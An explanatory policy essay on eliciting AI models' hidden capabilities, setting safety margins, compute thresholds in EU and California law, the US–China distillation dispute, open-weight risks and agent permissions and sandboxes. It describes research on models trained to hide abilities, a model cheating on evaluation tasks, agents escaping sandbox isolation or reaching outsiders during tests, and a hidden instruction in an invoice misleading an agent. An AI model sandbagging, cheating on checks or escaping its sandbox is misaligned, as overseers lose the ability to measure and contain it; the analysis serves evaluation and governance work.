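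In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the lock harder to undo. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it when the model had to write code. Later that year, one team at the UK AI Security Institute built models with hidden abilities and another tried to identify them. Training on a single correct example consistently restored full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of models with no hidden abilities, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that an ability was hidden. The reason for the increase hardly matters for a safety limit, since an attacker could get the same increase.

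These results support fine-tuning as the most reliable of the methods, but the researchers had hidden the abilities by training the models to perform badly. Abilities that go unused for other reasons may be harder to find. The experiments also tested only abilities the models already had, so they can't show how much a future tool would add.

### How large should the margin be?

Suppose a developer has decided that any model scoring 60 or more on a test of a dangerous ability needs stronger safeguards. Its model scores 40 with the developer's ordinary harness, which is 20 points below the threshold. The best of several harnesses, with a larger token budget, raises the score to 48, and fine-tuning raises it to 52. The real gap is therefore at most 8 points.

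How long those 8 points will last depends on how quickly tools, harnesses and training methods improve. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute would add 10 points on this test. The table converts three assumed rates of improvement, measured in equivalent training compute, into points and months:

| Yearly improvement from additions | Points per year | Time from 40 to 60 | Time from 52 to 60 |
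|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 | 50 months | 20 months |
| 10 times | 10.0 | 24 months | 10 months |
| 30 times | 14.8 | 16 months | 6.5 months |

If the developer tests every six months and expects the middle rate, it needs a margin of 5 points for improvements before the next test. It needs about 5 more for chance, since that is the margin of error on a score near 52 with 400 tasks. Subtracting both from 60 gives an alert threshold of 50. The model's score is above that, so the developer should add the safeguards now or investigate further. Using the original score of 40, which is below the threshold, the developer would have done neither.

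The rates in the table are assumptions because nobody has measured the true rates well. Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast them in work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to measure risks from AI. They extended Epoch AI's review of additions to estimate how the gains grow over time. They call the results very rough and admit to "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work". They mainly conclude that the data are insufficient and that researchers need to run experiments, especially on how additions combine and on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer therefore shouldn't treat any one rate as established, and should check whether a faster rate would change its decision.

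Improvements also arrive in jumps. Epoch AI estimated that a typical addition in 2023 improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. That would raise the score on this test by 7 to 15 points, so a single addition soon after the test could close the 8-point gap.

How long the margin must last depends on whether the developer can still change its decision. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards after the next test. If it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, the model will keep gaining tools as long as people use it. Lifland and colleagues say that any assessment of these cases should account for later additions. At 10 points a year, a 20-point margin would last only two years.

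### What the rules ask for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose safety policies cover elicitation, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies differ in how much they require. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version); and the safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

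| Rules | Elicitation | Assumed attacker | Margin | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate risks, but no specific duty to elicit | For weapons, from people with basic technical training to teams with millions of dollars | No specific margin | Every three to six months, and sooner for a significantly more capable model |
| Google | Seeks to use suitable harnesses, computing and other additions | For chemical, biological and similar weapons, people with low to medium resources | Alert thresholds with a safety buffer of unstated size | A new model's first release, and later versions with important gains |
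| OpenAI | Best available harness, highest settings and very few refusals | The attacker in each risk scenario, including one who can fine-tune if the weights will be public | No specific margin | New frontier models, much more capable agents, and major changes in how people can use a model |
| EU Code | State-of-the-art methods, which can include fine-tuning, harnesses and tools | Anyone likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study | An appropriate margin of unstated size | Important changes, including new tools, training or computing, and at least every six months for most leading models |

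The company frameworks are voluntary, and so is signing the Code, but signing gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on AI safety, so its main policy doesn't contain all its obligations.

None of the four gives a number for the margin, but Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a buffer of six times the effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in training methods. It also called for using 1% of compute for elicitation. In the example above, a sixfold increase adds 7.8 points. On a test where each tenfold increase adds 20 points, it would add 15.6.

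In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not fully followed that policy. It had run some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one risk area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods did not let it confidently predict later improvements. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal.

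Anthropic then replaced the numbers with a duty to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how later research would raise the model's abilities. It also scheduled a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let the company keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the limits. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this system with regular reports on risk. A fixed buffer can be wrong, but outsiders can check whether a company has kept to it much more easily than they can check a promise of significant effort.

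Google's alert thresholds are closest to the calculation in the example. They should warn early enough that a model doesn't reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If a model passes an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level, Google may raise the threshold. That is reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious, but it makes the buffer depend on the company's judgement at the time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation, which makes sense because attackers use different tools for each.

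The rules also differ on additions to a model that otherwise stays the same. The Code lists access to new tools as a reason to update an assessment, and OpenAI's list includes major new features. Google's triggers for a full assessment mostly concern new versions of a model, so a much better harness for an old version might not prompt one. Anthropic's regular reports cover all its public models, so they would cover such a change within about six months. All these triggers depend on the developer noticing the change, which is hard when a customer or an outside programmer builds the tool.

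Google and Anthropic take a different approach when assessing whether models can speed up AI research, which is to look at their effect on real research. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, but it doesn't expect this for AI research, because its staff are already trying to get the most out of its models there. It can therefore look at how much the models speed up their work. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress. Looking at real research reduces the problem of artificial tests, but the judgement is still difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

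### When the evaluator has to trust the developer

An outside evaluator may not know that the developer has a better harness or training method. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore asked OpenAI for a list of assurances. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model, and that it had told METR about any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

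METR tested two other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own, and the time horizon in Codex was below one hour, although the tasks were not exactly the same. This makes it less likely that METR missed a large gain from an ordinary change of harness, but it doesn't rule out a better method that OpenAI kept to itself.

METR set its margin by extrapolating the growth in time horizons six months ahead. It assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models 60 days before this one's release, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. That gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR then used 20 hours as its upper limit and still considered that too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. The forecast excluded sudden breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing.

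The result depends on how METR scored the attempts. In the main analysis, the upper end of the uncertainty range for the current model was 5 hours 50 minutes. When METR counted successful cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the upper end rose to 17.4 hours. The six-month forecast is about 2.3 times the upper end in the main analysis, and applying the same factor to 17.4 hours would give 40 hours. METR had good reasons to count cheating as failure, but the difference shows how much a margin can depend on decisions about individual tasks.

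METR also had little time. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the model and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. OpenAI could legally block any conclusions that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A year later, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. Anthropic could remove private information from the published review, but METR could say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the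 early warning threshold for AI research. Knowing what Anthropic was allowed to remove helps readers interpret this disagreement.

### Where should testers stop?

A common objection to maximum elicitation is that it takes a lot of work and is never finished, because testers can always try another prompt, harness or round of training. Anthropic's experience supports the first point. Its first policy required tests every three months, which the company found left too little time to test thoroughly and improve its methods. In one case, it finished three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation. It extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Longer intervals require a larger margin, because more tools and training can be added between tests.

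Testers can limit the work by matching the effort and access of a realistic attacker. If attackers can use a model only through a website that doesn't allow fine-tuning, testers don't need to spend months fine-tuning it, as they would if the company planned to publish the weights. But thousands of users may together discover more over several months than the company's testers do, so testers who match one attacker still need a safety margin.

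Testers can also stop early when the result is clear. In the example, once any method produces a reliable score above 60, the developer knows that the model needs stronger safeguards, and further elicitation won't change that. If the score is 5 and several very different methods raise it only to 7, more work is also unlikely to matter. Scores near the limit take the most work, but testers could still decide in advance to stop when, say, doubling their effort adds less than 2 points. The risk is that a new kind of tool may raise the score after ten variations of an old one have failed.

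When a model is close to the limit, the developer can also apply the safeguards without determining whether the model has reached it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons. This reduces the testing needed and protects against abilities that testing missed, but it hurts users if the safeguards block harmless work, as the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5 did. Better elicitation is therefore most useful when the safeguards have serious drawbacks and the score is close enough to the limit that the result could change the decision.

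## Who can control capability that is added outside the original training run?

Governments, developers, users and the companies that build products on a model each control part of what people add to it after training, and how much they can do depends mostly on who runs the model. A developer that hosts a model can filter requests, withdraw tools and close accounts, but it has no such power over a copy that someone has downloaded. Laws based on training compute cover the largest developers but mostly leave out later additions that take little compute.

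### What compute thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's provider then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and protecting the model from theft. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ calculations.

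The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common estimate for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold.

Developers also have to count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. Suppose the same developer has a model with 500 billion weights write 2 trillion tokens of practice problems, then trains on the best tenth. Writing takes about 2 calculations per weight per token, so generating the problems adds 2 × 10²⁴ calculations and brings the total to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. The discarded problems count too, because the developer had to generate them to find the best tenth.

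If the synthetic data were public, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total would drop back to about 9.1 × 10²⁴. The Commission allows this because such data may be impossible to tell from other public text. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer this close to the threshold has some room for judgement.

The table below compares the two laws. The California column follows the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation.

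| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher used for distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Adding tools or a harness | Adds no training compute | Adds no training compute |
| Changing someone else's model | New provider, as a rule, above a third of the original compute | No separate rule |

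Epoch AI asked whether a student model's compute total should include the compute used to train its teacher, and the Commission excludes it. This exclusion matters because a small student can acquire abilities from a teacher that took far more compute to train.

### When someone else changes the model

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For most models, the new provider has to document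 only its own changes, but for a model with systemic risk it takes on all the risk duties.

The Commission says that few modifications currently reach this level and that the rule is mainly for the future. But much smaller modifications can already matter. The additions in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review typically brought large gains for less than a tenth of the cost of pretraining. Lawyers at DLA Piper report that they have seen institutions materially change what open-weight models can do with far less than a third of the original compute (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

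A company that adds only tools doesn't become the model's provider either. It may become the provider of an AI system, a role with separate obligations under the Act, while the original developer stays responsible for the model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

California's law is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that it doesn't cover a company that only lightly fine-tunes a model. But it also counts the computing power used in the original training run when a developer modifies an earlier model, so a lawyer could argue that the company is covered.

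The law addresses additions in two other places. A developer has to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, although large developers decide what counts as substantial. And if a disaster involves a model combined with other software, the harm falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk only if the model didn't materially contribute, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because someone else built the harness.

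### Why keep a measure that tracks capability poorly?

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks. Epoch AI explains that before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods of training models to reason then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

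In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. That cuts the total to about a ninth. If training the first model took 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, training the cheaper one would take about 5.4 × 10²⁴, and the EU would no longer presume that it poses systemic risk, although it is just as capable.

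Compute still matters. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger training runs for its next flagship model. The saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 2023 threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It had listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

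The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can calculate its compute before training starts, whereas a test score comes only after training and depends on the harness, the token budget and the testers' effort. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. California officials must review the state's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check.

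The EU can also correct for models that the compute threshold misclassifies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has them. The Act's criteria for designation include the tools a model has access to. Compute therefore determines only who has to notify the Commission first. This system is weakest for small, heavily post-trained models, because the Commission has to notice them before it can designate them.

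### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The accused companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The agencies said that the distillation had gone on since at least late 2024, that it broke the American companies' terms of use, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

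China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. It said that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world, including in the United States, and that Washington applies a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point when he noted the irony that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data without asking permission, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

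In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller models. Government documents encourage distillation in general but don't tell companies to distil American models.

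These papers undercut the strongest version of China's defence. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that the ministry, in an earlier statement, flatly denied that Chinese companies distilled American models while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. But the papers are weak evidence for the covert industrial campaigns that the agencies allege, because they describe openly published research, some of it on a small scale. DeepSeek used 74 times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers when it distilled its own R1 into smaller models.

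The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner (2026) took a similar view in testimony to the US Senate, saying that distillation clearly helps but several other factors are at least as important. These include genuine innovation as well as illegitimate factors such as hacking and insiders.

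Nobody has published figures showing how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. The public accusations don't measure it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the accused companies could do. They have published some of their other work. Z.ai's report on GLM-5, for example, describes extensive reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things it didn't learn from another model's outputs. But a company accused of breaking another's terms has little reason to publish the details of any distillation, so such reports can't show that distillation played a small part.

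### What could governments and companies do about it?

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Breaking these terms is primarily a contract matter between the company and its customer. In talks in Chengdu in July, US officials argued that some distillation could also be theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

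Companies can detect suspicious use and close accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about such use through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a Fudan University article that cites Bloomberg. Better detection makes distillation harder, but a company can't easily tell a customer collecting training data from one with many ordinary questions, and it can't retrieve answers it has already sent.

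The US government has threatened stronger measures. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies on it, would be "on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that listing Chinese AI companies would effectively cut off US access without a licence, though the White House seemed to want to preserve open AI development. China has promised countermeasures if the United States acts.

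The case for such measures depends partly on how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. If distillation is the main reason for that progress, blocking it would slow the companies down a lot. White House official Michael Kratsios made a related argument in April that distilled abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But if Toner is right, a policy aimed only at distillation would leave most of the causes of Chinese progress in place.

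### After the weights are public

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, connect tools to it and build a harness around it, and the developer can't recall the copies. A better harness released two years later works with the old weights too. The developer's main chance to limit the model is therefore before it publishes the weights. For example, it could offer the model as a hosted service first and watch what people manage to do with it.

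Licences offer limited control. To count as open-source under the EU's AI Act, a licence must let people modify and redistribute the model. It may include reasonable safety terms that forbid particular dangerous uses, but these don't stop someone willing to break them. Providers of models with systemic risk have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles about every 80 days, which is within the range given earlier for the smaller token budget, open-weight models can complete tasks about a third to a sixth as long as the best closed models can. When a developer keeps a dangerous ability behind filters, defenders may therefore have only months to prepare before anyone can download a model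 with a similar ability.

In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from Z.ai (called Zhipu, its older name, in the report). An American developer found in September that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This five-month gap is within the UK institute's range, so the example supports the institute's estimate more than it shows a sudden change. It also covers only one kind of task.

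According to the committees, someone could strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Even if the original training had cost only $20 million, $5,000 would be 0.025% of the training cost, far below the EU's one-third rule. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks this autumn used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That would be a clear case of a harness giving a downloaded model abilities its developer doesn't control, though it isn't known whether the attacker needed the model to succeed.

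Open-weight models are also hard to track. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. The committees say that replacing such a model can take months, and they want the government to find out which models are running where and to support American alternatives. An American open-weight model would address worries about Chinese influence, but its developer couldn't recall it either.

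### Who decides which tools a model can use?

Tools give more people a chance to intervene, because a model can act only through software that carries out its calls. For example, if an accounting firm uses an agent to read invoices, prepare payments and run calculations in code, the people who control the software for each of these tasks could intervene.

A permission is a rule that determines whether the harness runs a call, refuses it or asks a person first. The firm might let the agent read invoices freely but require approval for each payment. It can also give the agent a bank login that can prepare payments but not send them. That is safer than telling the model not to send money, because the bank will refuse the payment even if a hidden instruction in an invoice misleads the model. Approvals are weaker when there are many, since someone who sees 200 requests a day may stop reading them.

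A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's code runs on a separate or virtual machine that holds only the files for the task. If the code deletes everything, the firm starts again with a fresh copy. A sandbox limits damage from code but not from tools that have to reach real systems, such as the firm's email. Isolation can also fail, as it did in OpenAI's July cybersecurity test.

Network limits determine which outside addresses the agent can contact. The firm might allow only its bank and the tax office. In the UK institute's July exercise, internet access let agents reach people outside the test. A list of allowed addresses works only if nobody can misuse the services on it. As described earlier, a tool meant for reading web pages let one of Anthropic's models run code on public websites.

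The developer, the company that deploys the model and the user can each set some of these limits. Their powers depend on where the weights are:

| Decision | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools to connect | Developer for its built-in tools, deployer or user for others | Whoever runs the model |
| What needs approval | Deployer, with some choices for the user | Whoever runs the model |
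| Whether to filter requests | Developer, and the deployer if it adds filters | Whoever runs the model |
| Whether to allow further training | Developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Whether to end access | Developer | Nobody can for every copy |

A developer that hosts both the model and a search tool can switch off the search tool for everyone within minutes. It has less control over a tool that runs on a customer's own computers. The tool's description, the model's calls and the results still pass through the developer's service, so the developer can look for dangerous use, refuse to process the requests or close the account. But the developer can't delete the tool, and the customer can connect the tool to another model.

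Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights can remove every permission check and network limit in the harness. The owners of outside services still have some control. A bank can refuse a payment and a laboratory can refuse to make a dangerous piece of DNA, whichever model prepared the request. This control doesn't extend to tools that run entirely on the same computer as the model, such as a code interpreter.
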